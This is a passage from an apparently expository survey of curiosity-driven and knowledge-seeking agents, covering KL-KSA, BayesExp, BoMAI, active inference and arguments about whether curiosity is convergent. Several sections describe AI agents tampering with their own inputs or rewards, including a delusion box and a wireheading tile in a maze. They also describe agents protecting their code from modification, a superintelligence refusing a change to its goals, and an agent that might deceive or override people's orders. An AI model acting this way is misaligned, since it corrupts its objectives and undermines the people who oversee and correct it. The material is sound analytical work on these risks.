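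Here *e* is the whole sequence of observations that a plan might produce. The ratio *ν*(*e*)/*ξ*(*e*) is the factor by which Bayes' rule would multiply the weight of *ν*. If every hypothesis gives an observation the same probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the observation adds nothing.

Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, A and B, and has three buttons. The lamp button lights a red lamp if A is true and a blue one if B is true. The die button rolls a fair eight-sided die under either hypothesis. The trap button permanently blanks the agent's screen under either hypothesis.

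| Button | If A is true | If B is true | Expected surprise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Red | Blue | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Die | Random number from 1 to 8 | Random number from 1 to 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Trap | Blank from now on | Blank from now on | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Each hypothesis gives the lamp colour it predicts a probability of 1, while the agent's average probability for that colour is ½. The ratio is 2 in both cases, so the expected information is ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With two presses available, an agent that seeks surprise rolls the die twice for 6 bits of surprise and never learns which hypothesis is true. KL-KSA presses the lamp button at least once, and it doesn't press the trap button first because the blank screen would hide the lamp.

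This is why KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps. Nothing it could observe inside one would favour any hypothesis over another, so entering means giving up all the information it could have collected elsewhere. Orseau contrasts this with an agent whose goal is to predict its future accurately, which might jump into the trap because it could predict everything perfectly there.

KL-KSA is cautious only while it has something left to learn, and only if it can recognise the trap. Once it has seen the lamp, all three buttons are worth 0 bits, so it has no reason to prefer the die to the trap. Suppose instead that it has ten safe buttons, each of which answers a separate yes-or-no question with even odds, and an eleventh that is a trap with probability one half. Pressing the eleventh button first yields 1 bit, plus the other 10 bits half the time, for an expected total of 6 bits, whereas pressing it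 last yields 11. An agent that plans eleven steps ahead will leave the risky button until last, but it will still press it, and such exploration can destroy an agent.

### A limited supply of information

KL-KSA can expect only a limited amount of information if its prior has finite entropy. By the chain rule from the previous section, the information from successive steps adds up to the information in the whole history. The total therefore equals the uncertainty the agent starts with minus the uncertainty it expects to have left:

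expected total information = entropy of the prior − expected entropy of the final beliefs

The entropy of the agent's final beliefs can't be negative, so its total expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of its prior. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses can expect to learn at most 10 bits, however long it runs. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) both use this bound in proofs about how much an agent explores.

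The bound doesn't help when the prior's entropy is infinite. An agent that considers every possible bias of a coin can keep learning about the coin forever, though ever more slowly. In the long run, it has to quadruple the total number of flips to gain each additional bit. AIXI's prior also has infinite entropy, because the many long programs together contribute an unlimited amount of entropy despite their tiny weights. Using the bound with all computable environments requires a prior that gives long programs even less weight.

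Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, and a finite bound makes it easier to see why. The agent always follows the plan from which it expects the most information. If it kept expecting at least, say, 0.01 bits from that plan, it would eventually collect more information than the bound allows. So the information it expects from the best plan must fall to almost nothing, and it expects no more than that from any other plan.

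If an agent expects to learn almost nothing from a plan, it already predicts the plan's results well. The expected information from a plan is a weighted average of how far the agent's predictions diverge from those of each hypothesis, and no term in this average is negative. So if the agent gives the true hypothesis a weight of one half and no plan offers more than 0.01 bits, its predictions diverge from the truth by at most 0.02 bits for any plan. With probability one, Bayes' rule also keeps the weight of the true hypothesis from drifting to zero, so a bound of this kind continues to hold as the agent learns.

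AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI learns what follows from the actions it takes, but generally not what would have followed from others. KL-KSA's knowledge is also limited, because it covers only the plans still open to the agent. If walking through one door permanently locks another, the agent may never learn what was behind the locked door.

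Leike and Hutter also asked how far such agents are from being computable. For agents with a finite lifetime, they prove that a program can find a nearly optimal action by revising its answer as it runs. The answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to tell when it has, and no limit on how long it might take.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau used the 2011 agent to study a different problem. An intelligent agent in the real world will probably find ways to control its own inputs, for example by tampering with a camera or with the device that delivers its reward. They represented all such shortcuts as a delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent gives the box a program that turns the real observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

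The comparison covers four agents that have the same kind of prior and plan in the same way but differ in their goals and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Reports the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as early as possible | Displays the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal |
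| Prediction-seeking | Number of correct predictions | Displays something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Weight of the hypotheses it rules out | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it uses the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. For an average reward of ½, this threshold is two thirds. The agent can still observe the real world while using the box, since it needs to falsify only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real world.

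The knowledge-seeking agent can learn from a delusion box that the box exists. But many possible worlds contain such a box, and the agent can't rule out any of them by watching a display it has programmed itself. To rule them out, the agent has to observe the world behind the box.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" and give full proofs only where they can. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers an ideal version that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated an approximation of AIXI in a small maze where one tile let the agent modify itself so that every later observation brought the maximum reward. As soon as that tile came within the six steps the agent could plan ahead, it stopped looking for the ordinary source of reward and went straight to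 the tile.

In a second version of their model, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Under simplified conditions, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, since the box supplies its reward. The knowledge seeker also has reason to protect its code, because a modified agent might stop choosing actions intelligently, but it still has to find something it can't predict. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for a general intelligence in the real world.

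### Can an agent fake knowledge?

Orseau explains the difference between the agents by claiming that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent that puts something into its environment already knows what it has put there, so observing it teaches the agent nothing. He thinks knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

KL-KSA's formula supports Orseau's claim in the simplest case. If the agent tells the box to display a sequence it has chosen, every hypothesis in which the box works gives that sequence a probability of 1, so the agent gains 0 bits of information. The claim is less secure for the 2011 agent. If its box could display static, the agent would count the static as knowledge, which Orseau accepts could be called self-delusion. The claim therefore needs a measure of knowledge that excludes noise and hypotheses that allow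 for it. An agent that considered only deterministic worlds would mistake each new frame of static for a discovery about the world's hidden rules.

It also requires an agent that knows everything its own programs will do. AIXI and its relatives have unlimited computing power, so they can work out the box's output before they see it. A real agent could have the box display the results of a calculation too long for the agent to do internally. The results would keep surprising it, so it would keep receiving a reward based on prediction error. It would learn only about arithmetic and stop learning about the world outside.

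Suppose an agent presses the lamp button, sees red, erases its memory of the result and presses again. If it adds up the information it gains at each step, judged by its beliefs at the time, it counts 1 bit per press and can go on forever. Leike and Hutter's formula for the information-seeking agent instead scores the complete sequence of observations, in which a second red lamp adds nothing to the first, so an agent that plans with it gains nothing by erasing its memory. But the formula assumes that the record is complete and that nothing else has altered it. In other work, Orseau and Ring let the environment read and write the agent's memory, and Orseau reports that the agent would generally find it hard to notice the changes.

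The deepest assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as its model of such an agent, which exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with the world. Its actions cannot alter how it calculates information gain. A robot does this calculation on a chip in the world and stores the result as a number in memory, which it might be able to overwrite. If the robot's goal is to make that number large, Ring and Orseau's argument about the reinforcement-learning agent also applies to it. To avoid this incentive to overwrite the number, the robot must judge plans by what it would really learn, using its present measure of knowledge, because it can then foresee that a false number would teach it nothing.

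Orseau calls the usual framework dualist for this reason. He considers it fairly safe as long as nothing can damage or alter the agent's "brain". Sensors and limbs can be part of the environment, so even a dualist agent can predict that a falling anvil would end its observations. Ring and Orseau's model with rewritable code is less dualist, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the code. Their argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Orseau's slogan, namely that an agent with an accurate memory, unlimited computing power and a measure of knowledge it can't corrupt has nothing to gain from deceiving itself.

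### Knowledge seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues built small versions of these agents and tested them mainly in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent could sense only whether each neighbouring tile was a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling possible futures, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared KL-KSA with Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, two agents that seek improbable observations. Square-KSA uses the 2011 utility, and Shannon-KSA uses its logarithm.

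In one condition, the agents knew the layout of the maze and only had to find out which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. They could learn at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Once an agent found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, and the dispenser's random output was the only unpredictable thing in the maze. The two surprise seekers stayed at the dispenser to watch it. Every action was now worth 0 bits to KL-KSA, so it wandered at random and covered slightly more of the maze.

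In the other condition, the agents also had to learn the layout and estimate separately how likely each tile was to pay out. KL-KSA now explored far more than the other two. In one run it came across the dispenser early and moved on. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still revisiting tiles to refine its estimates. In a separate experiment, Aslanides added a source of random observations to the environment. Both surprise seekers stayed with the noise, while KL-KSA explored normally.

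These results match the theory, but the researchers gave the agents a correct family of hypotheses and an exact way to update them. The experiments therefore don't show how a knowledge seeker would do if it had to learn what to represent, as the neural networks in the previous section do. The comparison with Shannon-KSA is also a little uncertain, because Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit and the planning method requires one, so the researchers had to choose a limit arbitrarily.

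Aslanides reports a result he could not explain. When the agents knew the maze's layout, both surprise seekers collected more reward than the AIXI approximation, the only agent trying to collect it. Anyone inferring the agents' goals from the reward they collected would have got them backwards. The surprise seekers had a reason to stay at the dispenser, since it was the maze's only source of randomness, but this doesn't explain why the AIXI approximation did poorly.

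### Exploring in bursts

Other theorists have used knowledge seeking to help reward-maximizing agents explore. One such agent, AIXI, can explore too little. Leike (2016) shows this in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* with what he calls a dogmatic prior. Under this prior, the agent starts out almost certain that any departure from some fixed policy will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the agent expects more than a tiny reward from the policy, it never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is wrong.

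Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration. At each step, it calculates how much information KL-KSA could expect to gain from the present position. If the amount exceeds a threshold, BayesExp acts as KL-KSA for long enough to cover most of the discounted future. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward, as AIXI would. The threshold gradually falls to zero, so even a dogmatic agent eventually tests its beliefs.

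Lattimore proved that the average gap between BayesExp's expected reward and that of the best policy tends to zero, provided the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow too quickly. As Leike and Hutter explain, BayesExp pursues reward only when no plan offers much information. By then it can predict the results of every plan fairly well, so the plan that looks best is nearly optimal. Its bursts of exploration also take up a shrinking share of its time.

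However, the guarantee compares BayesExp with the best policy from wherever the agent is. If a burst of exploration leads it into a trap where no policy earns any reward, the agent's performance still counts as optimal.

### Leaving exploration to a human

Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) keeps KL-KSA's measure of information but lets a person do the exploring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed it to have no reason to seek power in the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and gives it rewards. BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Its actions could affect the outside world only after that reward was final, so influence there would not increase the reward.

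In some episodes, a second person, called the mentor, chooses the actions instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. The probability of this depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn about both the world and the mentor's way of acting:

probability of exploring = *η* × expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1

The designers choose the constant *η*. Cohen and colleagues require a prior with finite entropy and use this to prove that the mentor steps in less and less often. The information BoMAI expects from an episode is at least the probability of exploring times the information that exploring would bring. That product is at least the squared probability of exploring divided by *η*. Since the total information is finite, the squared probabilities also have a finite sum.

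For example, suppose BoMAI starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and *η* is 0.1 per bit. By its own estimate, the squares of its exploration probabilities add up to at most 1. Each episode in which the chance of exploring is one half or higher adds at least a quarter to that sum, so BoMAI should expect no more than four such episodes.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include both the true world and the mentor's true policy. This requires so many hypotheses that nobody could run BoMAI as it stands. BoMAI also needs a mentor who is already generally intelligent. However, it never chooses its own experiments, because its interest in information only determines how often it asks the mentor for help. This removes much of the danger that a knowledge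 seeker would run a harmful experiment.

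## Knowledge and preference in a single objective: active inference

BayesExp and BoMAI keep information and reward separate and use a rule to decide when to explore. Active inference instead scores every plan with one quantity that covers both. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed active inference in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and researchers in machine learning and robotics have since adopted it. Its supporters see an advantage in not having to add a curiosity bonus, because the quantity already contains one.

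### From surprise to expected free energy

Active inference starts with perception. An agent receives an observation *o* but can't see the state *s* of the world that produced it, so it forms beliefs *q*(*s*) about that state. Its model *p*(*o*, *s*) gives the probability of each combination of observation and state. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, explain how the agent can score its beliefs by their variational free energy:

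*F* = E[ log *q*(*s*) − log *p*(*o*, *s*) ] = KL( *q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*) ) − log *p*(*o*)

The average is over the agent's beliefs. The divergence is zero if those beliefs match what Bayes' rule would give, and positive otherwise. The other term is the surprise of the observation, so free energy can't be lower than surprise. By adjusting its beliefs to reduce *F*, the agent brings them closer to the result of Bayes' rule without calculating it exactly, which is often infeasible. It can also act to bring about observations that are probable under its model.

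When the agent plans, it doesn't yet have the observations. It therefore uses expected free energy, and favours the plan *π* with the lowest value of

*G*(*π*) = −E[ KL( *q*(*s* | *o*, *π*) ‖ *q*(*s* | *π*) ) ] − E[ log *p̃*(*o*) ]

Here *q*(*s* | *π*) is the agent's beliefs about the state if it follows the plan, and *q*(*s* | *o*, *π*) is its beliefs once it has also observed *o*. Both averages are over the observations it predicts under the plan. The first is the expected information gain, or epistemic value. The second is the pragmatic value, which depends on *p̃*(*o*), a probability distribution that encodes the agent's goals by giving higher probability to the observations it prefers. Because both terms have minus signs, a plan has a low *G* if the agent expects it to yield information, preferred observations or both. If the agent is still learning its model, *G* has a further term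 for information about the model's parameters.

### A mouse in a maze

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) adapts an example from Friston and colleagues (2015). A simulated mouse starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze and can move twice. The cheese is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. Once the mouse enters the left or right arm, it can't leave. It finds cheese 98% of the time in the correct arm and 2% of the time in the other.

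The mouse's preferences, on a natural-log scale, are 6 for cheese, −6 for an empty arm and 0 for anything else. A preference of 6 means that cheese is e⁶ (about 400) times as probable under *p̃* as a neutral observation. The natural log also means that information is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

The table works out both terms for a single move, with the signs reversed so that higher totals are better.

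| Move | Information gain | Expected preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before seeing the cue* | | | |
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the cue | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Enter either arm | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| *After the cue has pointed left* | | | |
| Stay at the cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the left arm | 0 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Enter the right arm | 0 | −5.76 | −5.76 |

At first, each arm is equally likely to hold cheese or be empty, so the preferences cancel out. Entering an arm would tell the mouse slightly less than the cue would, because even the correct arm is sometimes empty. The mouse therefore goes to the cue. After that it has nothing more to learn about where the cheese is, and it enters the left arm.

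Sajid and colleagues' mouse went to the cue first in all 50 trials. The cheese stayed on the same side for long stretches, but they had given the mouse no way to learn this, so it started every trial treating both sides as equally likely. In a simulation in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, an agent that could learn from earlier trials eventually stopped visiting the cue. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* explains the behaviour of real rodents in the same way. They seem to deliberate at the junction in their first few trials in such a maze, and later they choose out of habit. They start deliberating again if the experimenters move the reward.

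How soon the mouse stops going to the cue depends on how it plans. Sajid and colleagues' mouse compares ten fixed sequences of two moves, such as going to the cue and then left. Its scores for these sequences don't include the cue's benefit in helping it choose the correct arm afterwards. By the arithmetic in the table, a mouse only 51% sure that the cheese is in the left arm would go straight there, because even this slight expectation of cheese outweighs the cue's advantage of 0.10 nats.

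A mouse that planned to go wherever the cue pointed would expect 5.76 from the cheese, compared with 0 for choosing an arm at even odds. It would therefore visit the cue first even without the epistemic term, just as the agent with the two boxes would pay for a peek. Sajid and colleagues also simulated a mouse that maximised only its expected preference, and it was as likely to wait at the centre as to visit the cue. This happened because the mouse scored fixed sequences of moves, though Sajid and colleagues attribute it to a failing of expected utility.

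### Goals as expectations

*Generalised free energy and active inference* treats reward as the log probability of an observation, so an agent prefers outcomes it considers more probable. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* likewise treats undesired outcomes as ones the agent doesn't expect. This is an unusual sense of "expect", since the mouse also knows that it has only an even chance of picking the correct arm. Millidge and colleagues recommend giving the agent two separate models, an accurate one of what is likely to happen and a biased one of what it wants to happen.

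Active inference measures goals and information in the same unit, so it doesn't need the explicit weight *β* that engineers use for a curiosity bonus. Designers still have to decide how to balance the two, because the scale of the preferences now sets that balance. If they multiply all the preferences by ten, information counts for a tenth as much relative to them. Sajid and colleagues mention that designers can emphasise preferences in this way.

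An agent with an epistemic term may not explore widely. In simulations from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026), active-inference agents mostly stayed around a single food source, where both the epistemic and preference terms were high. Mylonas contrasts them with agents that have no preferences and no epistemic term, and try to cover as many future paths of states and actions as they can. Agents that maximised empowerment, the influence of their actions on their future observations, behaved much like the active-inference agents.

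If *p̃* is flat, giving every observation the same probability, the pragmatic term is equal for all plans and only information gain affects the choice. Sajid and colleagues gave a third mouse flat preferences. It went to the cue and then had nothing left to learn, like KL-KSA after seeing the lamp. It stayed there or returned to the centre, and never went for the cheese.

### The dark room

One objection to the idea that organisms try to minimise surprise is that they would then be expected to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats this objection in a recent book and concludes that "the point of perception and action is not just to reduce surprise". *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes him and replies that surprise always depends on a particular model, which differs between species and between individuals.

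*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same reply in terms of entropy. The theory concerns the entropy of an organism's states given its model, and natural selection has given animals models in which states such as dehydration are improbable. Being shut in a dark room would therefore be very surprising to most animals, although *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that it might not surprise a bat.

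A mouse that stays at the centre of the maze can predict its next observation perfectly, but that observation is far more surprising than cheese when surprise is measured against the mouse's preferences. If we convert those preferences into probabilities over the seven possible observations, the centre has a surprise of 6.7 nats, compared with 0.7 for cheese in a given arm and 12.7 for an empty arm.

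This answers the objection, but the explanation depends on the organism's prior. With a different prior, the same theory would explain an animal that stayed in the dark. The reply also does not account for curiosity, which *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats as a separate question. An animal might leave the room just because it was hungry. An agent with flat preferences would not leave out of hunger, but the epistemic term gives it a reason to leave as long as it has something to learn outside.

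### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Friston and colleagues have argued for expected free energy roughly as follows. An organism must minimise free energy, and its actions affect its free energy in the future, so it must choose the actions that it expects to minimise free energy. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument leads to a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future (FEF):

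FEF = E[ log *q*(*s* | *o*) − log *p̃*(*o*, *s*) ]

*G* = E[ log *q*(*s* | *π*) − log *p̃*(*o*, *s*) ]

In both formulas, *p̃*(*o*, *s*) is the model biased towards preferred observations. The FEF uses the beliefs the agent would have after the observation, as variational free energy does, whereas *G* uses its beliefs beforehand. The difference between the two is the information gain:

*G* = FEF − expected information gain

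Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is "present by construction" rather than derived from variational inference. They also show that the FEF is an upper bound on the expected surprise of future observations under the biased model, so reducing it tightens the bound. *G* is usually a lower bound, so an agent that reduces it by seeking information moves it further from the expected surprise it is supposed to approximate.

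In their description, an agent that minimises the FEF pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible. That may overstate its aversion to information. If the agent's inference is exact, the FEF equals −E[log *p̃*(*o*)], which has no term that rewards or penalises information. For the mouse at even odds, the centre, the cue and both arms would score the same. Their criticism still holds, because such an agent has no curiosity.

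Sajid and colleagues answer that *G* can be an upper bound on the surprise of observations and plans taken together. This requires assuming that the agent considers a plan more probable the more information the plan offers. But that assumption builds a preference for information into the agent's prior, so it doesn't explain where the preference comes from.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) cites derivations from physics that apply to any system with a boundary between its inside and its surroundings. In these derivations, the probability of each course of internal states and actions is proportional to e^(−*G*), where *G* is expected free energy. If they are correct, expected free energy doesn't need to follow from variational free energy, because it already describes how such systems behave. This would support active inference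 as a theory of natural systems, though engineers could still build agents with other objectives.

Millidge and colleagues offer their own way to keep the epistemic term. They propose that an agent should minimise the divergence of the future it predicts from the future it wants, which they call the free energy of the expected future (FEEF):

FEEF = KL( *q*(*o*, *s* | *π*) ‖ *p̃*(*o*, *s*) )

This contains the same information gain as *G*. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (2021) generalises the point. An agent seeks information if it tries to match its predicted future to a desired distribution, but not if it only maximises reward or utility.

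However, the FEEF also favours states in which observations are hard to predict. Millidge and colleagues regard this as an additional exploratory term, but with flat preferences the FEEF depends only on the entropy of the agent's observations, which brings back the noisy-TV problem. In the earlier three-button example, an agent that minimised the FEEF would choose the die, whereas one that minimised *G* would choose the lamp.

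In another response, *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) agree that expected free energy doesn't have the form of a variational free energy. They start from the Bethe free energy, which does have that form but gives an agent no reason to look for information. They then constrain each future observation to have one definite value, reasoning that the agent knows it will observe something. With this constraint, their simulated agent plans to visit the cue and collects reward in more versions of the T-maze than an agent that minimises *G*.

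Apart from the appeal to physics, these answers all rely on something beyond free-energy minimisation, whether a prior that favours informative plans, a different objective or a constraint on future observations. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that curiosity follows from free-energy minimisation alone. It does not change how an agent that minimises *G* behaves, because the formula rewards information however the information term is derived.

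### An intrinsic reward from flat preferences

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, turn the case of flat preferences into an intrinsic reward for reinforcement learning. Their agent can see the whole state of its environment, so they keep only the information gain about how the environment works. They then subtract a penalty for chance:

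*U* = expected information gain − *λ* × expected entropy due to chance

Furutanpey and Dustdar's method, PRIME, is meant to make an agent explore whatever it can still learn about and then settle where the results of its actions vary least. They acknowledge that the penalty isn't part of expected free energy. It can also discourage useful exploration. Suppose *λ* is one half and the agent can flip the earlier coin of unknown bias. The first flip provides 0.28 bits of information and 0.72 bits of chance, so it scores 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08 bits, and the agent would do better with an action whose result it already knows. The working version of PRIME reduces or waives the penalty if it predicts enough novelty in the next few steps.

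The working version also measures information more crudely than the formula suggests. Furutanpey and Dustdar intended to use disagreement among several networks, but in practice there was hardly any. The information part of the reward therefore depends, in effect, only on how often the agent has taken the same action in a similar situation.

The PRIME experiments used two 10-by-10 grids, with 15 runs per method and 100 steps per episode. One grid contained randomly moving butterflies that the agent could catch. The other was a fixed maze with one exit. Only one agent, trained for comparison, received a reward for catching butterflies or finding the exit. The maze results are the best success rates over 20 successive episodes, averaged over the runs.

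| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
| Surprise minimisation | 2.71 | 1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

The agent that minimised surprise almost never found the exit. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute this to the dark-room problem, because an agent without preferences can keep its surprise low in a fixed maze by doing nothing. The disagreement agent had the opposite weakness and caught fewer butterflies than an agent that moved at random.

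PRIME did reasonably well on both grids with the same settings, but so did RND, which was more successful in the maze. The butterfly result also depends on the designers' decision to include the number of butterflies left in their description of a situation, which meant that every catch put the agent in a less familiar one.

By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. The other curiosity-driven agents also declined, while the agent with the task reward still reached the exit in every episode in 14 of its 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, since an agent without preferences has no reason to return to an exit it already knows. They suggest training an agent with PRIME before giving it a task, or using PRIME as a curiosity bonus alongside a task reward.

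### Learning what people want

Da Costa and colleagues apply active inference to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with people's intentions and interests. Because an agent's model of the world includes its preferences in this framework, they propose building agents that learn a good model of the world, including the models people have of it. Such an agent would learn what people want and could act accordingly.

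They define a person's well-being as log *P*(*d*), where *d* is the person's data and *P* is the person's own model, and harm as the negative of this, which is surprise. An AI system is aligned with a person to the extent that its behaviour is probable under that person's model.

As an illustration, they sketch an agent based on Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm. The agent's only preference is a distribution over a person's level of harm in which low levels are more probable. They write its expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is how far the predicted distribution of harm diverges from the preferred one, and ambiguity is how unreliably the agent's observations would indicate that level. The agent can reduce ambiguity by asking questions, so its curiosity gives it a reason to find out what someone wants before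 it acts. They expect it to learn to obey orders too, since disobedience would surprise the person who gave them.

Da Costa and colleagues say that nobody can yet apply these ideas beyond toy examples. Doing so would require an agent to learn models of people whose minds are organised differently from its own, which no active-inference agent can currently do. They point to AXIOM, an agent built on similar principles that mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps, but modelling the objects in a game is much easier than modelling a person.

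They also warn that understanding people doesn't make an agent benevolent, because a rival could use the same understanding to manipulate them. Even an agent that tried to improve someone's well-being might deceive them or override their explicit orders if it calculated that doing so would leave them better off. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that we may need to limit what such agents can do until the agents understand well enough what benefits people. They leave open how an agent should weigh one person's well-being against another's.

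Their definition of well-being creates a further problem, because people expect many things that they don't want. A commuter who expects a traffic jam isn't surprised to be in one, so the formula could count the jam as adding to her well-being. To avoid this, the agent would have to work out which of her expectations are forecasts and which are wishes, but her behaviour might fit several answers. The agent could also raise its estimate of her well-being by making her life more monotonous, or by teaching her to expect less.

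## Curiosity as a means, and the case that it is needed at the start

Curiosity bonuses, knowledge-seeking agents and expected free energy all give information a value of its own. Some writers on AI think a capable agent doesn't need this, because it would seek information as often as its goals required, just as a delivery robot checks a map to find its way. The main objection is that an agent may need curiosity to become capable in the first place.

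### The work that curiosity does

Soares wrote *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* in reply to economists, technologists and others who assume that an AI must be curious because it couldn't learn otherwise. He compares this with the assumption that an AI must have a survival instinct. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay intact, because it can't fetch coffee after being hit by a truck. If it can work this out, it will reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks, even without a fear of death.

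An AI with a difficult goal probably has to notice surprising or confusing things and keep studying them until it can explain them. People do this partly out of curiosity, but an AI could do it because explanations help it get what it wants. Soares accepts that an AI might still develop a drive something like human curiosity, but he denies that the usefulness of curious behaviour shows that it will.

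Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A trait is convergent if agents with very different goals would all tend to acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a good case for curiosity, which is that knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw. This is probably why animals evolved curiosity. A person who notices an odd patch of dirt may dig just to see what is there, and find treasure. An agent that tried to calculate the benefits of digging would seem to have nothing to base the calculation on.

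They answer that human instincts about what to investigate already reflect what has proved worth investigating over a long time. People are very curious about a strange squawk in the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured ground, and not curious at all about whether their hand is still attached in the morning. An agent could learn explicitly from past discoveries to estimate how often things of a certain kind turn out to matter, without knowing how they might matter this time.

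Suppose that one odd patch in 500 has held something worth 2,000 points, and that each dig uses up 1 point. Digging then gains 3 points on average, so the agent digs even though it expects to find nothing. If each dig used up 5 points, the agent would walk past.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent that estimates how useful information will be could choose what to investigate better than people do. Human curiosity is much older than science, and students often find the mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, although the mathematics is far more useful. Evolution would need many generations to correct this, but the agent could change its interests after a few examples.

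### Why an agent would not add the drive

An agent without curiosity might choose not to give itself any. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that if it made itself enjoy discovery, it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it would also predict that it would then spend some of its resources on discovery and make fewer cubes. It judges the change by its present goal, so it decides against it.

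They compare offering an agent curiosity to offering a person a pill that makes them delight in opening car doors. Opening the door is useful for getting into the car, but the delight wouldn't help the person buy groceries, and it might leave them opening and closing the door all day. A chess player protects pawns when this helps her win, and she would probably play worse if she became fond of them.

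In the two-box example from the start of this discussion, the agent without the drive will give up at most 50 points for an accurate peek at even odds, and the curious agent at most 60. If the fee is 55, the agent without the drive declines and expects 50 points, while the curious agent accepts and ends up with 45. At fees below 50 or above 60, the two agents act the same way. The drive therefore never raises the expected number of points, and sometimes lowers it.

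This holds only if the agent estimates the value of information correctly. An agent that consistently underestimated it could gain points from a drive to look more often. But if the agent noticed the error, it could raise its estimates instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, because any agent with limited resources gains from using them efficiently. An agent has a reason to do this if it treats its urge to explore as a clumsy way of finding useful things. But if knowledge has become a terminal goal, the agent would reason like the AI with the cubes and refuse a change that would leave it knowing less. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by making an exception for AIs that prefer to keep the drive.

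Their larger concession is that training may turn some of a large language model's instrumental strategies into terminal values, as happened in people. An AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though they expect these to differ from human curiosity. They think a superintelligence would most likely calculate the value of information, but they are more confident that it wouldn't care about curiosity in its human form. The concession covers any agent trained with a curiosity bonus, so their argument is strongest for an agent that has never had one.

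### An explorer that places no value on information

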